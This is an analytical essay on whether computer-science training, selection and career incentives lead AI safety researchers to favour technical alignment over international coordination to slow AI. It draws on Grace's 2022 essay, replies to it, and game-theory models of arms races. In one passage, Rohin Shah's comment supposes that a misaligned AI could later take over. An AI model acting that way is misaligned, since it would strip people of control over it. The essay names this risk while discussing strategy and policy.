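# How training and career incentives may shape AI researchers' judgments of what is feasible

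## The claim and the ways it could be true

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including, in the worst case, human extinction. One broad approach is technical alignment, which is research meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Another is international coordination, in which states or companies in several countries limit or slow AI development together, by treaty, shared rules or parallel restraint. The field can pursue both, but careers and donations devoted to one are mostly unavailable to the other, so people in the field need at least a rough idea of what effort on each would achieve.

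Critics say that many people in AI safety treat alignment as hard but worth trying, and coordination as hopeless. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) calls this having "different standards of ambition". The critics blame a computer-science education, ignorance of political science, and the money, status and identity that go with technical work.

A fair version of the claim that could still turn out to be wrong has two parts. The causal part is that AI researchers would rate coordination as more promising, relative to alignment, if they had trained and worked in another field with access to the same public facts. The second part is that they now rate coordination lower, relative to alignment, than the evidence supports. The causal part could be true even if the second is false, perhaps because a computer science degree teaches people something true about why AI treaties would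 not work.

### Whom it concerns

The complaint is mainly about technical alignment researchers, a small group within the much larger population of people who build or study AI systems. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A machine-learning researcher who thinks alignment is a fringe worry may well think AI treaties are pointless too, but that isn't a double standard, because they have a low opinion of both. A survey of AI researchers in general will mostly reach people like this, so it is weak evidence about the alignment researchers the critics have in mind.

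A similar suspicion applies to policy researchers, who study laws, institutions or international relations as they bear on AI, and to advocates, who try to persuade officials or the public. Their careers go better if problems can be solved politically. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that additional effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. The post tells readers to discount this argument because running such an organisation is a conflict of interest. It also cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. If those leaders are typical, the complaint fits the top of the field less well than it did in 2022, though naming a priority in a survey takes less commitment than assigning staff to it.

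### Tractability and the chance of success

Much of the argument depends on tractability, a word that people use loosely. Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort raises the chance of reaching a goal, which is different from the chance itself.

Suppose that doubling the effort on alignment would raise its chance of success from 5% to 7%, while a working international agreement has a 60% chance that extra effort would not change. Coordination is far more likely to succeed, but alignment is more tractable because extra work improves its chances. If success in either would be worth the same, someone choosing a career on these numbers should choose alignment, even if they fully expect the agreement to happen. Now suppose that more effort would raise coordination's chance from 3% to 6% and alignment's from 40% to 41%. Coordination is then the better place to work, though it is still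 unlikely to succeed. A person who says "coordination has a 3% chance, so I work on alignment" has not considered how much extra work would change each chance.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a more exact version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It breaks the good that one more person does into three factors:

good per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

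The factors are called scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve, so going from 5% solved to 7% solves about 2% of what remains. But doubling takes more people in a big field than in a small one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people work on alignment and 100 on coordination. If doubling the number on alignment gains two percentage points, each point takes 500 more people. If doubling the number on coordination gains only one point, that point takes 100 more people, so coordination is five times as tractable per added person even though it is less solvable.

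The 80,000 Hours framework scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. By that rule, "hard but worth trying" is a sensible thing to say about alignment, and equally sensible about a treaty. The framework also favours narrow problems over broad ones. "Combating malaria" looks better than "global health", for example, because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. If someone takes alignment to mean getting next year's models to follow instructions, and coordination to mean every state giving up AI for good, those definitions settle the comparison in alignment's favour. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could use definitions this way, and people could presumably also do it without noticing.

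According to the same account, solvability is also usually the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future, and the score comes down to judgment when a solution needs new techniques. Nobody has a track record in aligning systems far more capable than people, or in negotiating limits on them. Training and incentives can influence judgments most where data are lacking, which is why the suspicion is worth considering.

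### Four routes to a skewed judgment

**Training.** A discipline teaches facts and also habits about what counts as a problem and when to give up on one. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford students of that generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Similarly, computer scientists who spend years on problems that have a clear test of success and that a few clever people can solve may come to see slow work by many people as no progress at all.

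If training changes how people weigh facts rather than which facts they have, the gap between technical and political people's judgments of feasibility should widen with years of study. Researchers who follow the same students from entry to graduation should see their judgments shift. A briefing on the history of treaties should not narrow the gap much, because it would add facts without changing how people weigh them.

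**Unfamiliarity with political science.** Here a briefing should help a good deal. Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the title phrase for people with real competence in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack it. The standard example, which Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, also use, is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who championed the health benefits of vitamin C against the medical experts. The harder cases are what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need several fields at once. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewables: an engineer knows more about it than a layperson and is trespassing all the same. An agreement to limit AI looks like a question of this sort. It depends on what an inspector could detect in a data centre, and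 on why governments keep promises to rivals they distrust. An alignment researcher may be well placed on the inspector and no better than a newspaper reader on the governments. (A policy researcher who pronounces alignment unsolvable is trespassing in the other direction.)

If gaps in training explain these judgments, people who call coordination hopeless should know of few past agreements, picture only one or two forms an agreement could take, and change their estimates once somebody supplies the missing knowledge. Computer scientists with a second degree in international relations should judge its prospects much as other international-relations graduates do. Researchers with these gaps need not lack confidence, since people who make judgments outside their field typically feel well equipped to do so.

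**Selection** can also open a gap without anyone changing their mind. People who already find politics futile go into technical work, and some who lose faith in alignment move to policy or leave the field altogether. Mild sorting at each of several steps can add up to a wide difference between professions. If this is what happens, the gap should be nearly full-sized among first-year students and new recruits, stay the same size as they train, and appear again between those who leave and those who stay.

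Selection distorts how people interpret a consensus more than it distorts any one person's reasoning. People who think alignment is worth working on are more likely to become alignment researchers, so current researchers will tend to agree that it is. Each of them may have good reasons, but their agreement shouldn't be counted as many independent confirmations.

Incentives such as funding, status and identity work through motivated reasoning, which is reaching a conclusion partly because it suits one's interests or self-image. According to Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, people can rarely believe something just by wanting to. Usually they look harder for evidence on one side, give it too much weight, or read mixed evidence as favourable, and they feel they are just following the argument. One comfort Worsnip lists is avoiding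 an awkward trade-off. An alignment researcher who thinks coordination is hopeless doesn't have to ask whether to change jobs, as they would if they came to think it more tractable.

If career incentives shape researchers' judgments, opinions should vary with personal stakes even among people with the same education and knowledge. Opinions should shift after a change of employer or funder, and researchers should judge a weak argument for a treaty more harshly than an equally weak argument for a research programme. Money, status and identity should also produce different patterns. If money matters, people with secure incomes should differ from people who live on grants. If status matters, people should agree with whomever the community admires, even if they earn nothing from the field. If identity matters, its effect should outlast those of money and status, and be strongest in people who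 have called themselves alignment researchers longest. These predictions concern sincere belief. A gap between private and public statements would instead be a sign that someone privately thinks a treaty possible but says otherwise to please an employer.

A doctoral student in machine learning may choose the field, absorb its habits, read no political science and come to depend on its grants, all at the same time. A survey taken at a single point in time will not separate the effects of these four influences on judgments of what is feasible.

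### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Suppose alignment researchers put the chance of a working AI agreement at 5% and political scientists put it at 30%. If both groups mean the same thing by an agreement, at least one is wrong, but the figures do not show which, or whether both are. The alignment researchers may know how easily a company could hide a training run, while the political scientists may know how often hostile states have kept to limits they signed. Professions that know different things can be expected to disagree, so their disagreement is evidence of bias only when knowledge cannot account for it. Neither group's expertise shows that its estimate is right, either. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to empirical evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

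Explaining where a belief came from does not show that the belief is false. Logicians call the inference from a belief's origin to its falsehood a genetic fallacy. A person might conclude that coordination is hopeless purely because that conclusion suits their career, and they could still be right.

Worsnip argues persuasively that motives are sometimes relevant, against those who say one should simply examine the arguments. Suppose a billionaire sincerely believes, on sophisticated grounds, that income tax is theft. Motivated reasoning is common and would produce exactly this belief, so the fit between belief and interest is some evidence that the billionaire has misjudged the arguments. Going over the arguments again is a poor remedy because the same bias can affect the second look. It is also very hard to prove that somebody has given a consideration slightly too much weight, and estimates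 of tractability consist largely of such weights. On this view, the billionaire should become less confident.

The same reasoning often applies to both sides. When opinions are scattered at random, one side of a dispute may simply have made a mistake. Worsnip argues that everyone's reasoning is more likely to be motivated when opinions line up with interests. That would include both the alignment researcher who thinks treaties are hopeless and the treaty advocate who thinks they are achievable. But professions differ in what they know as well as in what they want, whereas billionaires have no special knowledge of whether tax is theft. A match between job and opinion is therefore weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than a match between wealth and opinion about tax.

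Vavova argues that an influence on a belief should trouble the person who holds it only if there is good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to suspect a mistake. Suppose someone takes part in an experiment, becomes convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients, and then learns that the experimenters used subliminal cues to push half the participants toward that conclusion. That person has a roughly even chance of having been primed and should be less sure. The mere possibility of having been primed, which applies to everybody, is not a reason to be less sure. "You only think that because you studied computer science" is, without more evidence, closer to that mere possibility. Cohen had better grounds for worry because he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, so the difference in opinion between their students suggested an error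 somewhere. Disagreement between computer scientists and political scientists doesn't suggest error in the same way, because the two fields are not equally good places to learn about treaties or about neural networks. To meet Vavova's condition, a critic would need further evidence, such as a record of technical people misjudging political questions that were later settled, or opinions that change with funding when the facts have not changed.

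Even then, a researcher who discovers that career and training have inflated their pessimism has reason only to hold it less firmly, because the discovery is not evidence that a treaty would work.

### What kinds of evidence there are

First-hand accounts, in which people in the field describe what they and their colleagues say and why, can reveal motives that statistics don't record, but they cannot show how common those motives are. A sincere denial is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people have little access to their own motivated reasoning. Sampling is another problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) selected interviewees partly for variety and seniority and partly because they were easy to track down. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that many of the interviewees criticised. The interviewees also often understood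 the same question differently.

Research in political science can show whether the common picture of coordination leaves things out. This matters for the unfamiliarity route, but a gap in the picture does not prove that the gap caused the pessimism. Studies of other professions are best at separating the effects of training from those of selection, because some follow the same students over time or compare newcomers with graduates. However, the effects of training in economics or law may not carry over to machine learning.

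Surveys can show whether technical and political people disagree, and by how much. Most cover how likely respondents think something is or whether they favour it, so they don't measure how much respondents think extra effort would achieve. Funding and staffing records show which incentives exist and how large they are, but not whether they changed anyone's opinion. Cases of technical people who took up politics can refute the claim that such people never do, or that it never works. There are few such cases, and the ones people remember are probably the successes.

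A much better test would follow the same people from before their training through several jobs, and ask them at each stage how much they think extra effort would improve the chances of success in alignment and in coordination.

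## What people in AI safety say about their own field

Much of the criticism of how people in AI safety think about coordination comes from within the field. The best-known example is an essay that Grace, a researcher at the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, published on 22 December 2022.

### The charge of different standards

Grace opens with a kind of conversation she had been hearing for years. Some people fear that AI might kill everyone and propose to prevent this by designing a godlike AI that is perfectly good. Others say this sounds ambitious. The first group reply that it matters a great deal and that they are very clever, so it might work. After 15 years they give up. The others then ask whether someone should try to stop companies from building the dangerous AI. The first group answer that this would mean coordinating large numbers of people, and that they "aren't delusional".

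She goes on to defend a milder claim. She has no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI down, though her first guess is "probably". She objects that people around her reject all the options with hardly any thought, when an equally large obstacle in alignment would make them work harder. The options range from less general funding for AI, through moving researchers to less risky projects, to halting a category of work until people are confident that it is safe. She accepts that the field does think about coordinating later, for instance when companies are about to deploy a very capable system, but she had seen little interest in slowing AI now.

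She calls the mood a "can't do attitude" and compares it to inviting a friend to the beach. The friend is expecting a package, and once you solve that, it might be windy, then a jacket needs washing, and then it is nearly dinner time. You may suspect that the friend just doesn't want to go. She argues that if people had treated alignment like this, the field would not exist, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to start it, would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. The comparison is apt, but a proposal with many separate faults would also attract a run of fresh objections. To tell reluctance from a response to real faults, one would have to see how the same people respond to an equally sketchy plan for alignment.

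Grace suggests several motives for dismissing the idea of slowing AI. Some people hope to live long enough to enjoy what advanced AI might bring, such as far longer lives, and a delay that hardly matters to posterity could make them miss it. Working out how to build a mind from mathematics is an absorbing project that feels right to join. People who love what technology has done for humanity find it painful to look like Luddites. Campaigning for slower AI also means obstructing somebody else's project, which is uncomfortable and seems to need more justification than pursuing one's own, and many AI developers are friends of people in AI safety. The phrase "slowing down AI" makes some people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they quickly drop the subject. She also suspects that people tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so that a delay that cannot last forever counts as no delay,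 and a regulation that would miss one dangerous project counts as worthless.

This list includes neither a computer-science education nor money. Most of the motives concern identity, friendship and hopes for the future, and they could affect a philosopher who works on AI risk as easily as an engineer. Only the habit of treating finite forces as unlimited looks much like an effect of training, and she offers that one as a weak guess. Some of the motives came up at least once when she talked to people and others are her guesses, but she does not say which are which. Someone's admission that they want to see the benefits in their own lifetime is fairly good evidence of their motives, and much stronger than a guess that other people fear looking like Luddites, particularly when the guess comes from someone arguing against them.

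She also reports that people tended to move toward her view when she argued with them in person. This is weak evidence that they had simply not thought about the subject, since people with a strong motive for their view ought to be harder to persuade. But friends may also agree out of politeness.

Most of the essay is about whether the pessimism is right, whatever its origin. Her main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, although it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to abstain. Technologies can also stall without deliberate restraint. Fleming noticed what mould does to bacteria in 1928,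 but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

She thinks people despair of coordination partly because they picture one agreement that binds every country against its own interests, and she uses simple payoff tables to question whether racing to build AI is in each country's interest. Countries with similar worries can pass similar laws without consulting each other, and stigma can keep researchers out of a field. The practical measures she lists include persuading funders and chip makers to stop advancing AI, restricting the supply of computing power, and having journals certify a discovery while withholding the details. She guesses that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would slow AI down by a decent amount, though she says she has little evidence.

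She also does not find the public hard to persuade. She explained the danger to Uber drivers and her therapist without much trouble, and a make-up artist ranted about it at length without being prompted. When she wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred replied, and dealing with them was much like dealing with Americans. She would still want the effort if it gained only a year or two, because alignment research would continue and geopolitics and public opinion might shift in that time.

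The essay's list of held-back technologies shows that restraint sometimes happens, but not how often, because the cases were chosen as examples of restraint. One reader of the essay pointed out that countries have curbed nuclear power far more than nuclear weapons. If AI went the same way, the world would lose many of its benefits and keep the military systems.

Grace warns that AI safety is a large community, that she has only a "one-person window" into it, and that people in Washington or elsewhere in Berkeley may talk differently.

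### Reasons against trying to slow AI

Several of the objections she was answering do not depend on coordination being hopeless. Scott Alexander had set out some of them earlier in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asks readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He says AI safety is like that, and that people worried about safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly hurt the ones that respond to shame, and give the lead to companies such as Facebook that cared less. He asks whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The dates are invented, and he concedes that a gap of thirty years might change the answer by giving alignment research time to transform itself.

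He considers several routes to regulation, including a coalition with trade unions and civil libertarians, rules that big companies would welcome because they shut out smaller rivals, limits on training data, and safety standards that other countries might copy. His main difficulty is China, because American rules do not bind it and an agreement with it "sounds really hard". When he put this to people in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment. He replies, "Okay, fine, you win this one." This is the clearest admission of the double standard that anyone on the sceptical side has made, because he had been judging a treaty on its own rather than against technical alignment. But he concedes only the point about difficulty, which does not settle which problem one more person would do more to solve.

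Alexander also values the alliance with the companies, which employ safety teams, fund them well and let them use the latest models. Future alignment researchers will mostly come from the ranks of AI researchers, who generally like AI research and might come to see safety people as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Dependence on the companies is a sound reason not to antagonise them, but it could also lead safety researchers to overrate that reason, and a reader can't tell from his essay whether it has. Grace answers that many AI researchers fear the same catastrophe, so pressing for caution is a way of cooperating with them, and that people outside AI safety could press for it if insiders cannot.

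She quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected that trying to regulate AI research would turn AI researchers against people working on safety. She answers his first prediction with the example of the strep vaccines, where regulators held up research that could have saved lives.

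Grace also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that delay achieves too little. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Because suitable chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, he argued, five more developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Restraint by the leading developers would therefore postpone the deadline for solving alignment, but would not remove it unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Someone could accept this argument and still want the delay. Grace doubts that the delay would be so short, because regulation and public distaste have often slowed other technologies by much more than a year or two.

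Readers who discussed the essay online added an objection from virology. Governments went on funding gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more infectious or more deadly in order to study them, even after a pandemic, although its dangers are obvious and it has few powerful defenders. These readers asked why governments would do better with AI. Another reader answered that the United States had already imposed costly and unprecedented restrictions on sales of AI chips to China, so it evidently puts AI in a different category. That reply is only half convincing, because the chip controls show that a government will restrict a rival's AI, while an agreement would require it to restrict its own.

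Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave three reasons in a comment that another reader quoted under a copy of Grace's essay. The first was that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown, leaving an "overhang" of unused capacity that would make it easier for a later misaligned AI to take over. The second was that slowing would tend to penalise careful developers. For example, the public might demand limits on companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence, and miss companies that build the same thing, call it a powerful tool and have no safety team. The third, which he said applied to him in particular, was that he has limited time and thought it better spent on alignment techniques.

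The first two reasons are about what would happen if the effort succeeded in slowing AI. A person could hold them and still think a slowdown quite achievable, so "hopeless" is the wrong word for them. The third is a good argument for someone with Shah's skills, but if everyone in a technical field acts on it, the field will do almost nothing about coordination, which from outside would look the same as contempt for it.

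Miles Brundage, who then led policy research at OpenAI, wrote in comments on Grace's essay that "slowing down AI" lumped together measures as different as limiting access to computing power, moving people into safety work, agreeing on best practices and raising the alarm, many of which were already under way. He preferred to reserve the phrase for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them, and agreed that the field had done relatively little of this. The accusation of neglect is strong under this narrower definition, but then Grace cannot use the easier measures on her list as evidence that slowing AI is feasible. Two days later, Brundage added that safety's main shortages were good ideas and people to carry them out, and that companies could exercise much more restraint without stopping deployment or seriously harming their interests. His job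 at OpenAI gave him inside knowledge of one of these companies, but also a personal stake in the question.

A computer-science education does not explain all of this scepticism. Alexander is a psychiatrist, Byrnes trained as a physicist, and Yudkowsky never went to university. They shared a community and a theory of AI risk. Brundage, the policy specialist, saw considerable room for restraint, as the critics would predict, but a handful of people who happened to write down their views is weak evidence.

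### Each field counting on the other

In 2019, AI safety researchers discussing coordination on an online forum described something close to the reverse of Grace's picture. The discussion began when one participant asked who, apart from one centre at Oxford, was working out how to achieve global coordination on AI, and where they were talking about it. The participant had noticed that many technical researchers no longer aimed at a complete solution and were instead looking for partial solutions that would buy time for coordination, or that would only help in a better coordinated world.

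Someone then showed the questioner a small sample of private documents by governance researchers. In all of them, the researchers seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in technical work would produce AI that was safe and able to compete with less careful designs. On that assumption, the main job of coordination is to stop developers from skimping on safety to get ahead. But technical researchers were saying that perhaps no feasible investment would produce such AI, and that the world would at some point have to stop, limit or slow AI development. They were counting on much stronger coordination than the governance researchers were planning for.

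Motivated reasoning does not explain this pattern well. It should make people optimistic about their own work, but here the technical researchers were pessimistic about alignment. Ignorance of the neighbouring field is a better explanation, because each group knew the difficulties of its own problem and had only a rough idea of the other's. The 2019 account is also easier to reconcile with Grace's than it first appears. A researcher can write a plan that relies on governments slowing AI down without asking how that would happen, and may find the idea absurd when someone does ask.

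One participant had formed the same impression of governance researchers who had little contact with technical alignment. Another, whose view lay between the two camps, roughly estimated a 10% chance of transformative general AI within twenty years, a 6% chance of getting one that resisted correction, and a 5% chance of the extreme cooperation that the questioner had in mind. This person still wanted more people to work on such cooperation despite the low odds, an attitude that critics say the field reserves for alignment. The participant was also content for many governance researchers to pursue smaller, likelier agreements that would build credibility.

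The questioner doubted that it would be easy to share the bad news about alignment. One acquaintance had left an AI safety organisation partly because they had come to believe that building safe, competitive AI was too difficult, or at least that the organisation's approach could not achieve it. Another had said privately that they had little idea how their research would ever contribute to such AI, but had apparently never written this publicly. The questioner thought most safety researchers probably did not see it as their job to produce evidence of difficulty.

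If such departures are common, a survey of current alignment researchers will be too optimistic because it misses the people who left. However, the evidence is one person's account of two acquaintances, only one of whom had left. Another participant replied that the account differed strongly from their own impressions, and they dropped the matter because settling it would have meant discussing particular people.

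Policy researchers also seem to have left the problem to one another. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, he heard answers like "I think somebody else is working on the plan" and "Maybe the plan is a secret." The second answer may have been partly true, since participants in the 2019 discussion said that governance researchers kept some work private for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. A technical researcher who judged governance research by its publications would have underestimated it.

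### Later confirmations and denials

People who knew the field well disagreed about whether Grace had described it correctly. A researcher who had left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for academia in about 2017 wrote that her opening dialogue matched their own experience, and thought they had even heard people call AI governance work delusional. An organiser of the forum where they were writing denied that coordination was a fraught subject, saying that people suggested it all the time and that some plans were more promising than others. A participant from Berkeley's safety research circles added that people there generally respected governance work. The researcher and the organiser had many acquaintances in common but reported very different attitudes, so no single account can establish which attitude prevailed.

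The organiser was also pessimistic, but said this was because governments had handled the pandemic badly and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a prominent member of the community, had just turned out to be a fraudster. These are reasons for pessimism, but they bear more on whom to trust in general than on how international agreements work.

Other readers proposed explanations that she had not stressed. One suspected that people in AI safety lack experience of politics, feel uncomfortable with it and think poorly of governments, and therefore wrongly conclude that they would do more good elsewhere. This is close to the critics' argument from unfamiliarity, but the reader gave no examples. Another wrote that people in some jobs can be denied a promotion or fired merely for associating with those who want to suppress AI research. Such pressure would change what people say in public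 before it changed what they believe, so some who seemed contemptuous of coordination may only have been cautious.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in May 2024, reports on 17 interviews that turned up more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewers had expected. Insiders can evidently misjudge how much their colleagues agree.

Attitudes have also changed since 2022. One community member, who had been hesitant about a draft of Grace's essay, later recalled that strategy shifted greatly around the time it appeared and that slowing AI became a much more common goal. This person was still uneasy that complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation were winning support for a slowdown, because the same complaints would apply to many technologies that pose no comparable danger. On the community's main forum, a user who classified a set of posts about AI found that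 34% clearly concerned governance and another 12% possibly did. The person who had asked why governance got so little attention replied that the front page was what mattered. A friend had also suggested to this person that many of the most capable people had already moved into governance or outreach and no longer needed to impress other members by posting. If so, the field is less technical than it now appears from the forum.

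In a 2026 post arguing for more advocacy, the head of CeSIA attributes much of the field's remaining reluctance to engage in politics to aversion and learned helplessness, and says people can be taught out of it. The post reports that more and more people with technical backgrounds are joining advocacy organisations, where they often do well if they work beside colleagues who know the institutions. This is evidence that the reluctance comes from unfamiliarity with politics rather than a fixed difference in temperament, though the people who volunteer for advocacy are probably those best suited to it. According to the same post, another writer argued in 2025 that low awareness of the risk was the main obstacle but had given up on persuading policymakers, which suggests that people can turn toward politics and still be pessimistic about governments.

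Some technical researchers now also think the main difficulty lies outside research. The CeSIA post quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Five years earlier, he thought that resolving misalignment would take extraordinary new insights. He now thinks that about forty known measures, none of which seems very hard, would remove much of the problem, but that AI companies have far less time and appetite for them than he had expected. A reader of the post recalled that he meant AI of roughly human ability, not systems far beyond it.

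## What political science would add to the usual picture of coordination

Some people in AI safety blame the field's pessimism about coordination on ignorance of politics. They assume that technical researchers rely on a cruder account of coordination than political scientists do, and that a better account would make these researchers more hopeful. The first assumption is at least partly true, but the second is much more doubtful, because many people who know the better account are not hopeful either.

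### The prisoner's dilemma

The crude account of coordination is usually the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented in about 1950. In the original story, two prisoners each choose between staying silent and informing on the other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses dollars instead. Each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and get $1 each instead of $3.

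Someone who sees AI development this way will conclude that countries won't hold back unless something forces them to. One person in technical AI safety, listing the beliefs behind their next career step, could not see coordination happening without a world government and mass surveillance. Grace also thinks people commonly picture something on this scale. Both reports come from people who disagree with the view, so they don't show how common it is.

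Grace answers that people coordinate in many situations that are nothing like a prisoner's dilemma. For example, the whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Whether building advanced AI is more like eating sand or informing on a fellow prisoner depends on what each side expects to get from it.

### When racing pays

Grace starts with an ordinary arms race, which is a prisoner's dilemma between two sides that own 10 units each. Building weapons uses up 1 unit. A side that builds alone takes everything the other side has, for a net gain of 9. If both build, neither takes anything and each loses 1.

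She then adds a probability, p, that building by one or both sides ends in a disaster in which each side loses 10. A side that builds alone gets 9 without a disaster and −11 with one, for an average of 9 − 20p. A side that abstains while the other builds loses 10 either way, to conquest or to the disaster. If both build, each gets −1 without a disaster and −11 with one, for an average of −1 − 10p.

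| Your expected payoff | The other side abstains | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You abstain | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Grace works through the case where p is 0.5 and describes the two extremes, but her payoffs also give exact boundaries. If the other side abstains, building is better only when 9 − 20p is above zero, so p must be below 0.45. If the other side builds, building is better only when −1 − 10p is above −10, so p must be below 0.9. When p is below 0.45, building is therefore better whatever the other side does, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When p is above 0.9, abstaining is better whatever the other side does.

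When the risk of disaster, p, is between 45% and 90%, each side should copy the other. At 50%, a side that breaks a mutual pause expects to lose 1, so it has no reason to do so. But if its rival is building, it expects to lose 6 by building too and 10 by abstaining. If it is unsure what its rival will do, abstaining is better when the chance that the rival also abstains is above 0.9/p − 1. This threshold is 80% when the risk of disaster is 50%, but only 20% when the risk is 75%.

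So a judgment about politics depends partly on a judgment about technology. Two people with the same opinion of American and Chinese leaders can disagree about whether a pause would hold, because one puts the risk of disaster at 10% and the other at 60%. This makes it harder to defend the combination of views that critics complain about, that alignment is very hard and that coordination will fail. A researcher who thinks alignment is very hard should also think the risk is high, and when the risk is high there is little or no reason to race. To stay pessimistic about coordination, that researcher needs another reason, most plausibly that the people in charge don't believe the risk is so high. If one government puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 60%, the first will build regardless, and the second will see this and build too. The researcher's pessimism is then about whether anyone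 can persuade governments, a subject that computer-science degrees teach little about.

Grace made up the numbers, and changing them moves the boundaries a lot. If a disaster means a loss of 100 instead of 10, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 8%. If the loss is still 10 but winning is worth 100, a side will break a mutual pause at any risk below 90%. Some of Grace's friends put a similarly high value on winning. They say that if there is any hope of surviving, the whole future depends on who wins, and the other side probably has worse values or would make more foolish choices. They are already using a more complicated model than the prisoner's dilemma. They could learn more about the other side from political science, but not how much winning is worth.

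A low risk doesn't always favour racing, either. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and each side's safety work is half as useful to the other side as to itself. The best choice is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because this takes the rival halfway to full safety. Grace says these models probably aren't very good, but they are at least more careful than the intuition that one side should race because its rival is racing.

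### Fear, repetition and inspection

International-relations scholars have studied situations like the middle range of Grace's model for decades. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), starts from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter most wants to share the stag, but one who suspects that somebody else will leave may leave first. Grace's four payoffs have the same order as the hunters' preferences when p is between 0.45 and 0.9. A stag hunt lacks the prisoner's dilemma's temptation to exploit a partner who cooperates, so only distrust prevents cooperation.

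States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade. Governments often don't notice this effect. They know their own weapons are for defence, assume everyone else knows it too, and take any objection as a sign of hostility.

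Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when it brings larger gains, when its collapse would do more harm, when cheating brings smaller rewards, when a victim of cheating loses less, and when each side has better reason to expect the other to cooperate. Governments can influence all of these without a world government. Jervis gives the most weight to the victim's loss, because a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's lead was large enough to keep it safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Someone who believes that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive is making the supporters' argument, and whether it is right depends largely on how fast AI systems improve and what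 they can do.

Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compares what happens if only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build, and recommends building. Jervis points out that it never mentions the possibility that neither builds. Critics see the same omission in technical researchers' thinking about AI. Since an army officer made it too, the habit may come from thinking on behalf of one side in a rivalry rather than from studying computer science.

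Much also depends on weapons technology. Jervis asks whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether a state can tell its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones. Peaceful states are worst off when attacking is easier and the weapons look alike. Missiles on submarines are a better case, at least if states want them only for retaliation. They are of little use against the other side's submarines, so each side can build more without threatening its rival's ability to retaliate. AI looks less promising in this respect, since the same chips can train a system to find software flaws for repair or for attack.

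Leaders can also be wrong about the technology. Before 1914, European governments thought attacking was much easier than defending, so each had a reason to strike first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Better technical knowledge might have made them more cautious, and people who know AI well could have a similar influence if governments listened to them.

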